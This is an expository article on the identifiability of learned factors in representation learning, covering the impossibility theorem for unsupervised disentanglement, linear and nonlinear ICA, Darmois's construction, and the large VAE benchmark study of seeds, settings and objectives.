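# Impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and the identifiability of learned factors

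## Hidden factors, learned representations and what identifiability means

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that is easier to use. Much work in the field assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors of variation, produced the data. For a picture of a lamp, these include the lamp's position and brightness. An ideal list would give each factor its own entry, and researchers call such a list disentangled.

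Hidden factors are identifiable if the data contain enough information to recover them. Statisticians and econometricians worked out this concept long before deep learning, and it matters most to people who want to interpret a trained model. If two different sets of hidden factors would have produced exactly the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them. For that reason, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call it futile to interpret the quantities that an unidentifiable model yields.

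### From factors to data and back

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard picture, in which data are generated in two steps. A natural process or a rendering program first draws a vector of factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) from a distribution p(z), then produces an observation x from z. In the simplest version, the second step is deterministic, so x = g(z) for some fixed function g, called the mixing function. The learner receives many samples of x but has no access to z or g.

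*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which each image shows a white square on a black background. The two factors are p, the horizontal position of the square's centre, and r, half its side length. The mixing function paints the point (u, v) white if |u − p| ≤ r and |v| ≤ r, and black otherwise. A 64 by 64 pixel image consists of 4,096 numbers, but only two quantities vary between images.

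An encoder is a function f, usually a neural network, that maps an observation x to a vector f(x), called the representation. A decoder maps the vector back to an observation. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of model used in most of the work that Locatello and colleagues examined, both parts are probabilistic. The designer fixes a simple distribution for the hidden variables, typically independent Gaussians. The decoder network defines how likely each image is given the values of those variables, and the encoder network approximates the distribution of hidden values given an image. Training adjusts both networks to minimise an approximation to the negative log-likelihood of the data, and users normally take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation. This objective doesn't refer to position or size, so a VAE with two hidden variables could reconstruct every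 square perfectly even if neither variable matched the position.

### What counts as disentangled

The common intuition is that in a disentangled representation, changing one factor changes only one coordinate. The representation (p, r) meets this condition because sliding the square changes only the first coordinate and enlarging it changes only the second. The coordinates (p − r, p + r), which are the positions of the square's left and right edges, determine the image just as well as the centre and size do. But sliding or enlarging the square changes both of these coordinates, so this representation is entangled with respect to p and r.

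Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, conclude that the definition should combine modularity (each coordinate reflects at most one factor) with explicitness (the factors can be worked out from the representation). They give the example of an encoder that sends every input to the same point, which satisfies modularity only because its coordinates carry no information. A rotation of the factors keeps all the information but mixes the factors within each coordinate.

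In the simplest case, the representation has exactly d coordinates and the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) is smooth with a smooth inverse. If each factor changes only one coordinate, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ has a single non-zero entry in each column. The matrix is also invertible, so those entries must lie in different rows. Each coordinate is therefore a one-to-one function of exactly one factor.

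Outside that case, opinions differ. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, noted that the field had no generally agreed definition, and Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, found the same lack of agreement six years later. The 2018 paper's proposal starts from the symmetries of the world, the transformations that change some aspect of a scene and leave others alone. One older reading reverses the slogan and requires a change in one coordinate to correspond to a change in one factor. The two readings give different answers when, for instance, a representation stores the position twice. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) counts factors as disentangled if the representation encodes them in orthogonal directions, even if those directions don't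 match the coordinates, so a rotated copy of (p, r) qualifies.

Dependence between factors also makes disentanglement harder to test. In an example from Almudévar and Ortega, a coordinate that records only a fruit's shape still carries a good deal of information about its colour, since most bananas are yellow. A test that looks for statistical traces of colour in that coordinate will find them even if the encoder is perfect. Changing one factor while holding the others fixed avoids this problem, but requires the ability to make such changes.

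### Identifiability, and two coins

A statistical model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the textbook definition: the model is identifiable if equal distributions imply equal parameters,

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂.

This is a property of the model and not of any algorithm for fitting it. It concerns what one could learn from unlimited data.

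Two models of a coin illustrate identifiability. In the first, the coin lands heads with probability θ. This model is identifiable because unlimited tosses would reveal the frequency of heads, which is θ. In the second, a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. A billion tosses would determine the ratio to several decimal places but reveal nothing about μ except its sign. Setting σ to 1 makes the answer unique, but only by assumption.

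The second coin is typical of models with hidden variables. The data usually determine something about the parameter but not its full value, and the useful question is what they leave undetermined. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define this ambiguity for representations. Let the ambiguity be a class G of transformations, such as all reorderings of the coordinates. An encoder f identifies the factors z up to G if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in G.

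### Six ambiguities and what survives them

The table lists ambiguities roughly from mildest to worst, but a row does not always include the ones above it. For example, the third row does not include the second, because a rotation does not stretch anything.

| What the data cannot rule out | A permitted representation of the square | What an interpreter can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and sign changes | (−r, p) | Each coordinate is one factor, in its original units |
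| Rescaling of each coordinate | (3r, p/2) | Each coordinate is one factor, in unknown units |
| Rotation | ((p − r)/√2, (p + r)/√2) | Distances and angles between images are right; single coordinates mean nothing |
| Any invertible linear map | (p + 2r, 3p − r) | Some linear readout recovers each factor; distances and angles are arbitrary |
| Mixing within blocks | (a(p, q), b(p, q), r), with q a vertical position | One group of coordinates concerns location, another size |
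| Arbitrary invertible mixing | any invertible pair of functions of p and r | The representation contains the information somewhere |

The first two are harmless for most purposes. Nelson and colleagues ask whether a model should record an object's position from left to right or from right to left, and there is no reasonable way to decide. Scale is also arbitrary in independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers statistically independent sources from observed mixtures. Multiplying a source by ten and dividing its weight in the mixture by ten leaves the data unchanged. If the mixing function is nonlinear, the rescaling may be nonlinear too. An interpreter can then rank images by the size of the square they show, without knowing which end of the ranking is largest, but cannot say that one difference in size is twice another. Some results are weaker still. Hyvärinen and colleagues point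 out that certain simple models recover only the square of each factor. If p is the object's position measured from the middle of the frame, p² determines its distance from the middle but not which side it is on.

Rotation can mix the factors, so that a learned coordinate no longer corresponds to any single one of them. Suppose the factors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. Their joint density depends only on the length of the vector z, which rotation doesn't change, so the rotated factors have the same distribution as the original ones. A model can therefore rotate the factors, undo the rotation inside the mixing function, and fit the data equally well. For example, it could represent an object by its left and right edges instead of its centre and size.

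When hidden variables are identified only up to a linear map and a shift, normalising them removes stretching and shifting but leaves an unknown rotation, as *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) explains. The choice between rotations and general linear maps has practical consequences because they preserve different properties. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances and angles, whereas general linear maps with shifts preserve only such things as whether points lie on a line and how many dimensions a subspace has.

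*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports a small experiment on a two-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits. The experiment applied an invertible linear map to the network's hidden vectors and built the inverse map into the final layer. The network's predictions did not change, and its output scores moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. Yet the cosine similarities between hidden vectors shifted substantially. Those similarities therefore depend on the chosen basis, so they cannot establish that the network treats two digits as alike.

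Recovering factors only up to mixing within blocks is often good enough. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) recovers each hidden variable, itself a vector, up to a separate invertible map, which is enough to find how the variables relate to one another. Many other cases fall between full disentanglement and arbitrary mixing. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) draws a graph linking true factors to learned coordinates, and calls a model partially disentangled when the graph is neither a one-to-one matching nor the complete graph, in which every factor is linked to every coordinate. The complete graph represents arbitrary mixing, which Locatello and colleagues proved remains possible when the factors are independent and the mixing function is unrestricted.

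### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

So far "identifiable" has covered two different claims, and Nelson and colleagues separate them. Train the same model twice, to the best achievable loss, and call the encoders f and f′. The model is statistically identifiable up to a class G if some h in G always turns one into the other, f = h ∘ f′. It is structurally identifiable if some h in G always turns the encoder into the true factors, h ∘ f = u, where u(x) denotes the factors behind x. The first claim compares runs with each other, and the second compares them with the process that generated the data. (Their definitions also allow a small error ε, because real networks rarely match exactly.)

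Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability if G contains the inverses and compositions of its members. If h ∘ f = u and h′ ∘ f′ = u, then f = h⁻¹ ∘ h′ ∘ f′, and h⁻¹ ∘ h′ belongs to G. The argument also works for approximate recovery if there is a limit to how much the maps in G can stretch distances.

The converse fails, because a model can return the same result consistently without matching the process that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Under the usual conditions, least squares returns the same line every time, so the slope is statistically identifiable even though the true relationship is not linear. In the square example, an architecture might for some reason be biased towards edges. A hundred training runs might then all return (p − r, p + r), even though the program that drew the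 images sampled centre and size. Repeated runs share an architecture, a loss and a data set, so they can also share a bias unrelated to how the data were generated.

A structural claim also assumes that there is one true list of factors, which is questionable. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current fix the voltage, so only two of the four vary freely. A model that finds voltage and a model that finds only temperature and current have both found something real. Which description is appropriate depends on its intended use, so we cannot choose between them from the representation alone.

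Terminology differs across fields. *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (2021) defines statistical identifiability so that it also depends on the estimation procedure. In that usage the implication is reversed, and statistical identifiability implies structural identifiability.

### Scoring recovery

When researchers know the true factors, as with synthetic images, they usually compute the correlation between every factor and every learned coordinate, then match factors to coordinates one to one so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible. This average is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An MCC of 1 means that each factor has its own coordinate, up to sign and scale. When theory guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, the appropriate score is R², the share of the factors' variance explained by a linear prediction from the whole representation.

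The same matching can compare two training runs when the true factors are unknown. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which introduced a family of identifiable models, uses it to compare learned factors with the true ones in simulations, and to compare runs from different random initialisations on real photographs. A high score between runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability.

The MCC can mislead even when the true factors are known. Joshi and colleagues tested it on hand-built encoders whose degree of entanglement they knew in advance. When the true factors correlate strongly with one another, the MCC of a thoroughly mixed linear encoder approaches 1, because any blend of near-identical factors resembles each of them. Small samples also inflate the MCC, because its matching step picks out the largest chance correlations. A representation of pure noise scored 0.83 with as many coordinates as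 factors and only two samples per coordinate. Joshi and colleagues recommend using far more samples than coordinates and reporting a random encoder's score alongside that of the encoder being evaluated. R² remained reliable in both tests, but it does not distinguish a disentangled representation from a linear mixture.

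## Why independent factors cannot be recovered from the data alone

Statisticians first encountered the problem in factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements, such as scores on different tests, by a few hidden factors. The method assumes that the factors z are independent Gaussians with unit variance and that the measurements x are a linear mixture of them, x = Az, usually with some noise. The goal is to find the matrix A and use it to recover the factors.

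Gaussian data cannot determine the mixing matrix A. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. There are n(n + 1)/2 of these for n measurements, but a square A has n² entries. Ten measurements therefore give 55 equations for 100 unknowns. The shortfall of 45 is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions, and the data determine A only up to such a rotation.

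Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. As noted earlier, the rotated factors Qz have the same distribution as z. A model with factors Qz and mixing matrix AQᵀ therefore fits the data exactly as well as the true model. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this ambiguity the factor rotation indeterminacy.

### Why linear ICA succeeds

If the factors are not Gaussian and the mixing is still linear, the rotation ambiguity disappears. For example, if two independent factors are each uniform between −1 and 1, their joint values fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the coordinates are dependent because when one is near its maximum, the other must be near zero. An analyst looking for independent coordinates can therefore tell the square from the diamond, but could not tell a round Gaussian cloud from a rotated copy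 because rotation leaves its distribution unchanged.

Linear ICA uses this difference. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) states the exact condition. If x = Az with A invertible, and the factors z are independent with at most one Gaussian, the distribution of x determines the factors up to order and scale.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for factors with smooth densities. Suppose y is a set of linear combinations of the measurements that are independent of one another. Then y is also linear in the true factors z, so y = Qz for some matrix Q. If we scale both y and z to unit variance, Q must be orthogonal and z = Qᵀy. It remains to show that Q can only reorder the factors and flip their signs.

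Write pᵢ for the density of factor i. The log-density of y is the sum of the terms log pᵢ(zᵢ), where each zᵢ is a linear combination of the entries of y. But the entries of y are independent, so the log-density must also be a sum of separate functions of y₁, y₂ and so on. Differentiating a sum of that kind by one entry and then by a different one gives zero. Doing the same to the terms log pᵢ(zᵢ) gives the condition

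Σᵢ q_ki q_li dᵢ = 0 for all k ≠ l, where dᵢ = (log pᵢ)″(zᵢ).

With two factors and a rotation by an angle θ, this reduces to

sin θ cos θ (d₁ − d₂) = 0.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the rotation only swaps factors or flips their signs, or d₁ equals d₂ at every point. Since d₁ depends only on z₁ and d₂ only on z₂, they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, which makes the distribution Gaussian. A rotation by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees is therefore possible only if both factors are Gaussian.

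In the general case, the condition is that QDQᵀ is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ. The columns of Q are eigenvectors of QDQᵀ. If the factors are not Gaussian, there is a point at which all the dᵢ differ. QDQᵀ then has distinct diagonal entries, so its eigenvectors, and therefore the columns of Q, lie along the coordinate axes. For Gaussian factors with unit variance, D is a multiple of the identity, so every Q satisfies the condition.

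### Darmois's construction

Nonlinear mixing removes both clues that linear ICA relies on. One is the shape of each factor's distribution. A nonlinear function can stretch a uniform variable into a Gaussian one or the reverse, so if the mixing function may include any such stretching, the shape no longer helps identify the factor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) concludes that non-Gaussianity adds no information in the nonlinear case.

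The other clue is independence itself. In 1952 the French statistician Georges Darmois gave a recipe that produces independent components from almost any data. Take two observed variables X₁ and X₂ with a joint density, and define

y = g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Suppose X₁ is a person's height and X₂ is their weight. Then y is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of the people are in the lowest tenth for weight, another tenth are in the next, and so on. So y has the same uniform distribution at every height and is therefore independent of height. This argument does not depend on the process that determined height and weight.

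Height and a person's weight percentile among people of the same height are independent components that together determine the data. Starting from weight instead gives a different pair, and so does starting from a combination of the two, such as body mass index. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a last step: the analyst can stretch each component separately until it has the same distribution as one of the true factors. The resulting components are independent, match the true factors' distributions and reproduce the data, yet they can be arbitrary mixtures of those factors.

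*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a party where several microphones record overlapping conversations, and the task is to recover each voice. If independence were the only criterion, the raw recording from any one microphone could be accepted as a single voice. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* calls this kind of outcome absurd.

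For n variables, the recipe takes them in order and sets yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Different orderings generally give different solutions. Gresele and colleagues also point out that the yᵢ are independent even if the true factors are not. An analyst who finds independent components has therefore learned nothing about whether the true factors are independent.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. Their theorem, as restated in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020), is that for a random vector of any distribution, some transformation turns the components into independent standard Gaussians while applying only a monotonic function to the first. The proof treats the variables one at a time and makes each new one independent of those before it, much as Gram–Schmidt makes vectors perpendicular. Since the analyst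 can transform the vector in any way before starting, there are infinitely many sets of independent components.

According to Buchholz and colleagues, the 1999 paper also gave a different kind of counterexample, based on measure-preserving maps. These maps move individual points but leave the distribution unchanged, as a rotation does to a round Gaussian cloud. The 2019 theorem uses a map of this kind.

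### The 2019 theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues concerns any vector z of d > 1 factors whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_d). For every such distribution P, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps T from the support of z (the set of values that z can take) onto itself with these two properties:

- ∂Tᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u
- P(z ≤ u) = P(T(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support

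Because of the condition on the derivatives, changing any single factor changes every coordinate of T(z), so T(z) is completely entangled. The condition on probabilities means that T(z) has the same distribution as z.

Impossibility follows because two processes with different factors can produce the same distribution of data. In the first, the factors z have distribution P and the data are x = g(z), where g is the mixing function. In the second, the factors ẑ also have distribution P, but the data are x = g(T⁻¹(ẑ)). Since T preserves P, so does its inverse, and x has the same distribution in both processes. Suppose an algorithm, given unlimited samples from the first process, returns a perfectly disentangled encoder. Given unlimited samples from the second, it would return the same encoder, but each coordinate of that encoder would mix all the entries of ẑ. The algorithm therefore fails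 on at least one of the processes, and it cannot determine from the samples which process produced them.

The proof builds T explicitly, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is the factor's cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
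3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix Q that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo the stretching by applying Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

The steps combine into T = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ Q ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F. Every step except Q acts on each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule ∂Tᵢ/∂uⱼ equals Qᵢⱼ times a ratio of slopes that is non-zero almost everywhere. Since Qᵢⱼ is non-zero, the derivative is also non-zero almost everywhere.

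To finish the proof, we need infinitely many orthogonal matrices without zeros. Locatello and colleagues choose α between 0 and ½ and form the vector v whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). This vector has length 1, and the matrix Q = I − 2vvᵀ reflects space through the plane perpendicular to it. The diagonal entries 1 − 2vᵢ² and off-diagonal entries −2vᵢvⱼ are never zero. Each α gives a different Q, and so a different T. For two factors, α ≈ 0.146 gives a 45-degree rotation with one axis flipped.

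### An example with two uniform factors

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each already equals its own percentile, so step 1 changes nothing. Step 2 turns them into Gaussian values a₁ and a₂, and a 45-degree rotation then gives (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and (a₁ + a₂)/√2. The table shows the calculation for four points.

| Factors (z₁, z₂) | Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
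|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 0.99) | (−0.70, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Raising z₁ from 0.50 to 0.84 while z₂ stays at 0.50 raises both new coordinates from 0.50 to about 0.76. Raising z₂ by the same amount instead lowers one coordinate to 0.24 and raises the other to 0.76.

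Even so, the new coordinates are independent and uniform. For example, the first exceeds 0.5 exactly when z₁ > z₂, and the second exceeds 0.5 exactly when z₁ + z₂ > 1. Each happens half the time. Both happen in one of the four triangles formed by the unit square's diagonals, which is a quarter of the time, as independence requires. Mapping to a Gaussian before the rotation and back afterward fills the square evenly again, whereas rotating the square directly would have produced a diamond and revealed the mixing.

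Suppose a program draws a white square in an image, using z₁ to set its horizontal position and z₂ to set its size. A second program could sample two different coordinates uniformly, convert them to position and size, and draw the square. Its first coordinate would be high for small squares on the right, and its second would be high for large squares on the right. Both programs would produce any given image with the same probability, so no one could tell from the images which program made them.

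### Testing the premises

Real factors often depend on each other, and the impossibility result extends to that case. The theorem that Locatello and colleagues published in 2019 covers only factorised distributions, though they expected a similar result for others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues repeated this caveat in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Khemakhem and colleagues had the step needed to extend the result. Let G be the Hyvärinen–Pajunen transformation that turns dependent factors into independent Gaussians. Then G⁻¹(QG(z)) has exactly the same distribution as z, for any orthogonal Q. So neither dependence between the factors nor knowledge of their exact distribution is enough to recover them. The argument requires the distribution to be the same for every observation, so it doesn't apply if the distribution varies with something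 the learner can observe, such as a class label.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the factors have a density, which excludes discrete factors such as a choice between three shapes. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, acknowledges that the benchmark data sets in this field mostly have discrete factors. But discrete factors can have the same problem. If every combination of shape and colour is equally likely, any reshuffling of the combinations preserves the distribution, and most reshufflings mix shape with colour.

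Restricting the mixing function is more promising. The rival model uses g ∘ T⁻¹ in place of g, so the argument works only if both functions are allowed. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict linear ICA. For two uniform factors, T bends straight lines, so if g is linear, g ∘ T⁻¹ is not, and an analyst who knows that the mixing is linear can reject it. Some classes of nonlinear functions also exclude the rivals, but an ordinary neural network is flexible enough to approximate both functions. Researchers who train VAEs usually make the problem worse by assuming Gaussian hidden variables. A decoder can then absorb a rotation Q of these variables into its first layer by replacing the weight matrix W with WQᵀ. The new network has the same size and produces the same images. Even a penalty on the sum of squared weights would not separate the two decoders, since rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

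With unrestricted mixing, the data do not determine even Gaussian factors up to a rotation, so a linear readout may fail to recover them. Take two independent standard Gaussian factors and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This twist preserves areas and distances from the origin, so the distribution stays the same, but it turns straight lines through the origin into spirals, which no linear map can undo. Of the ambiguities listed earlier, the one that applies here is arbitrary invertible mixing that preserves the distribution.

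The remaining premise is that the learner sees only the distribution of x, so more data of the same kind do not help. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as k-nearest neighbours converges to the right answer as labelled examples accumulate. Other kinds of data, such as time series, can help. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that Darmois's counterexample assumes separate, unordered samples. In a time series, the true factors must be independent of each other across time steps as well as within each one, and components built by Darmois's construction need not meet that stronger condition.

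### Was the result new?

Locatello and colleagues describe their result as perhaps unsurprising and write that readers familiar with ICA or causality might have expected it. Hyvärinen and colleagues call it a slight variation on Darmois.

Locatello describes several differences between the 2019 theorem and Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result. The 2019 theorem allows the step from factors to data to be random, whereas the 1999 result assumed a deterministic function. It does not require observations and factors to be in the same space. It covers any density that factorises, and its map goes from one set of factors to another instead of from data to factors. Locatello gives most weight to a conceptual difference. Hyvärinen and Pajunen constructed alternative solutions to the ICA problem, while the 2019 theorem shows that infinitely many of the alternatives are completely entangled with the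 true factors.

The point about dimensions matters in practice because a 4,096-pixel image of a square has only two factors. The other points are less significant. The 1999 paper already used measure-preserving maps, and Khemakhem and colleagues present the argument using percentiles, Gaussians and rotation as well known, so most of the theorem's mathematics was old. The theorem mattered because researchers had proposed a series of VAE variants to encourage disentanglement and, as Khemakhem and colleagues observe, none of those proposals included a proof that the model was identifiable.

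### Are the rival models contrived?

A more serious objection is that nature would never produce data this way. Gresele and colleagues make this precise with a principle from causal inference, which holds that the parts of a natural process do not carry information about one another. They regard both solutions as violating it. In Darmois's solution, the first observed variable depends on only one inferred component, the second on only two, and so on, a pattern one would not expect from a real process. In the rotation-based solution, the mixing function contains the factors' own distribution functions Fᵢ, as if the acoustics of a room had adapted to what the speakers were saying.

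Turning that intuition into a test is difficult. Gresele and colleagues examined an existing criterion, information-geometric causal inference, which checks whether the mixing function stretches space most where factor values are most common. A match would suggest fine-tuning. But if the factors are uniform, all values are equally common, and every mixing function passes. Darmois's recipe always returns uniform components, so its solutions pass too. Gresele and colleagues therefore proposed a new criterion that constrains the mixing function itself.

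Whether T seems contrived also depends on which factors one starts from. The inverse of T has the same form as T, with Qᵀ in place of Q, so someone who believed that ẑ was the true list of factors would see z as the contrived nonlinear blend. The objection must therefore rest on g ∘ T⁻¹ being a less plausible mixing function than g, which is an assumption about how the world produces data. The objection also has little force against the Gaussian rotation in a VAE, where the rival decoder differs from the original by a single matrix multiplication in the first layer.

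Locatello and colleagues accept that real processes may have structure that a learner could exploit, so disentanglement may be possible in practice. They do not claim that the rival models describe how real data are generated. Under the theorem, a particular training run may still find the true factors, but the data distribution alone cannot guarantee that it will.

### Why both the model and the data need a bias

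Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires inductive biases in both the learning method and the data. The method needs a bias to select one set of solutions from those that fit equally well, and the data must have a structure that matches this bias, or the method will select the wrong set.

Linear ICA combines an assumption about the data with a bias in the model. It assumes that non-Gaussian factors were mixed linearly, and it searches only for linear unmixing functions. If the data satisfy the assumption but the analyst fits a flexible neural network and requires only independent outputs, the network can return T(z) instead of the true factors z, because nothing in its training uses the fact that the true mixing is linear. If the analyst searches only for linear functions but the true mixing is nonlinear, the answer may be statistically identifiable, in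 the terms of Nelson and colleagues, but in general it will not be structurally identifiable, because the model's bias does not match the data.

VAEs also have biases that their designers did not choose for this purpose. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which VAE training pushed the decoder towards functions in which each hidden variable changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the others. This preference can make training favour a model over its rotated copy, or the reverse. Whether it favours the true factors depends on the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how often standard methods succeed.

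## The 12,000-model study of seeds, settings and objectives

Locatello and colleagues trained a VAE for every combination of six objectives, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. Repeating the work would take one graphics processor about two and a half years. Each objective adds a term to the ordinary VAE loss or emphasises one already in it, and the regularisation strength is the weight on that term. The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights. If two runs differ only in their seed, any difference in how well they disentangle is due to chance.

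Locatello and colleagues settled the design in advance and held everything else constant. Every model used the same convolutional architecture with ten hidden variables, the same optimiser, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. The team knew the true factors for every data set but did not use them in training. They used them afterwards to score the models, and report computing more than 150,000 scores.

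### Six objectives and six scores

An ordinary VAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from a simple Gaussian chosen in advance. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, usually above 1, which limits how much information the hidden variables can carry and pushes them towards independence. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on that information and gradually loosens it, so the network can learn the most important factor first and others later. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent, and differ mainly in how they estimate it. DIP-VAE-I penalises correlations between the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II between random samples from the encoder.

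All six objectives encourage independent coordinates. By Theorem 1, independence is not enough to identify the factors, so any reliable success would have to come from some further bias.

The scores measure disentanglement in different ways. For the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, the researcher holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and checks whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the representation. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and measures the difference in how much they carry. The SAP score makes a similar comparison using prediction error. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity measure the extent to which each coordinate relates to only one factor. All the scores except Modularity correlated with one another, strongly on some data sets and mildly on the rest.

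### How much the objective explains

To separate the effect of the method from that of the random seed, Locatello and colleagues used a regression to predict each score on each data set. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% is variation between runs that differ only in their seed. Little of it can come from noise in the scoring, because the researchers later computed the scores twice from 10,000 examples and obtained similar rankings.

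Locatello et al. concluded that seeds and regularisation strengths seem to matter more than the objective. Together they clearly do, explaining 63% of the variance in scores against the objective's 37%. But the seed alone explains 41%, only slightly more than the objective, and the regularisation strength explains 22%. The figures therefore don't support the stronger claim that luck matters far more than the choice of method.

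The averages also conceal large differences between data sets. The table below averages the published shares over the six scores. (Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

| Data set | Images | Objective | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on black | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | The same shapes in random colours | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | White shapes on random noise | 19% | 13% | 68% |
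| Scream-dSprites | Shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream* | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| Shapes3D | A coloured object in a coloured room | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Cars3D | Computer-generated cars | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | 65% | 18% | 17% |

On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the objective explains more of the variance than regularization strength and seed combined. On Noisy-dSprites it explains less than a fifth. Its share varies even more for individual scores. For the BetaVAE score, the objective explains 1% of the variance on Cars3D and 89% on Scream-dSprites. AnnealedVAE may account for part of the 89%, since it performed poorly on Scream-dSprites and one objective that fails outright is enough to create a large variance between objectives.

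A 2020 journal version added a data set and a score, for a total of more than 14,000 models. Locatello and colleagues repeat the 2019 figures in the text, 37% for the objective alone and 59% for the objective and strength together, but the entries in their table average about 43% and 64%. That leaves 36% for the seed, less than the objective's share. Most of the change comes from the new score, the Interventional Robustness Score, which measures how much a coordinate moves when other factors change. The objective alone explains about 70% of the variance in that score. Without that score, the averages are about 38% and 60%, close to the 2019 figures. Whether the seed or the objective explains more of the variance therefore depends on which scores are included, although seed and strength together explain more than the objective either way.

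The seed still matters to someone training a model. The six objectives' ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and no objective was consistently best. On Cars3D, a run with a lucky seed and a poor regularization strength often beat a run with an unlucky seed and a good strength.

### Choosing a good run without labels

Training many models and keeping the best would reduce the role of luck, but all six scores require the true factors, usually for thousands of images. A hundred labelled examples may be enough, though the scores then become less stable. Locatello and colleagues argue that unsupervised work should not use such scores to select models at all. Anyone who has the labels could train on them, and the fair comparison would then be with supervised methods. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best score has shown that a good model exists but has not given others a way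 to find it.

The researchers looked for a way to choose models and settings without labels on the new data. They found no rule of thumb, because the best objective and regularization strength varied with the data set and the disentanglement score. Reconstruction error, the VAE's loss and the total correlation of the samples are all available during training, but they correlated only somewhat with the disentanglement scores and in no consistent pattern. Theorem 1 gives reason to expect this for measures of fit.

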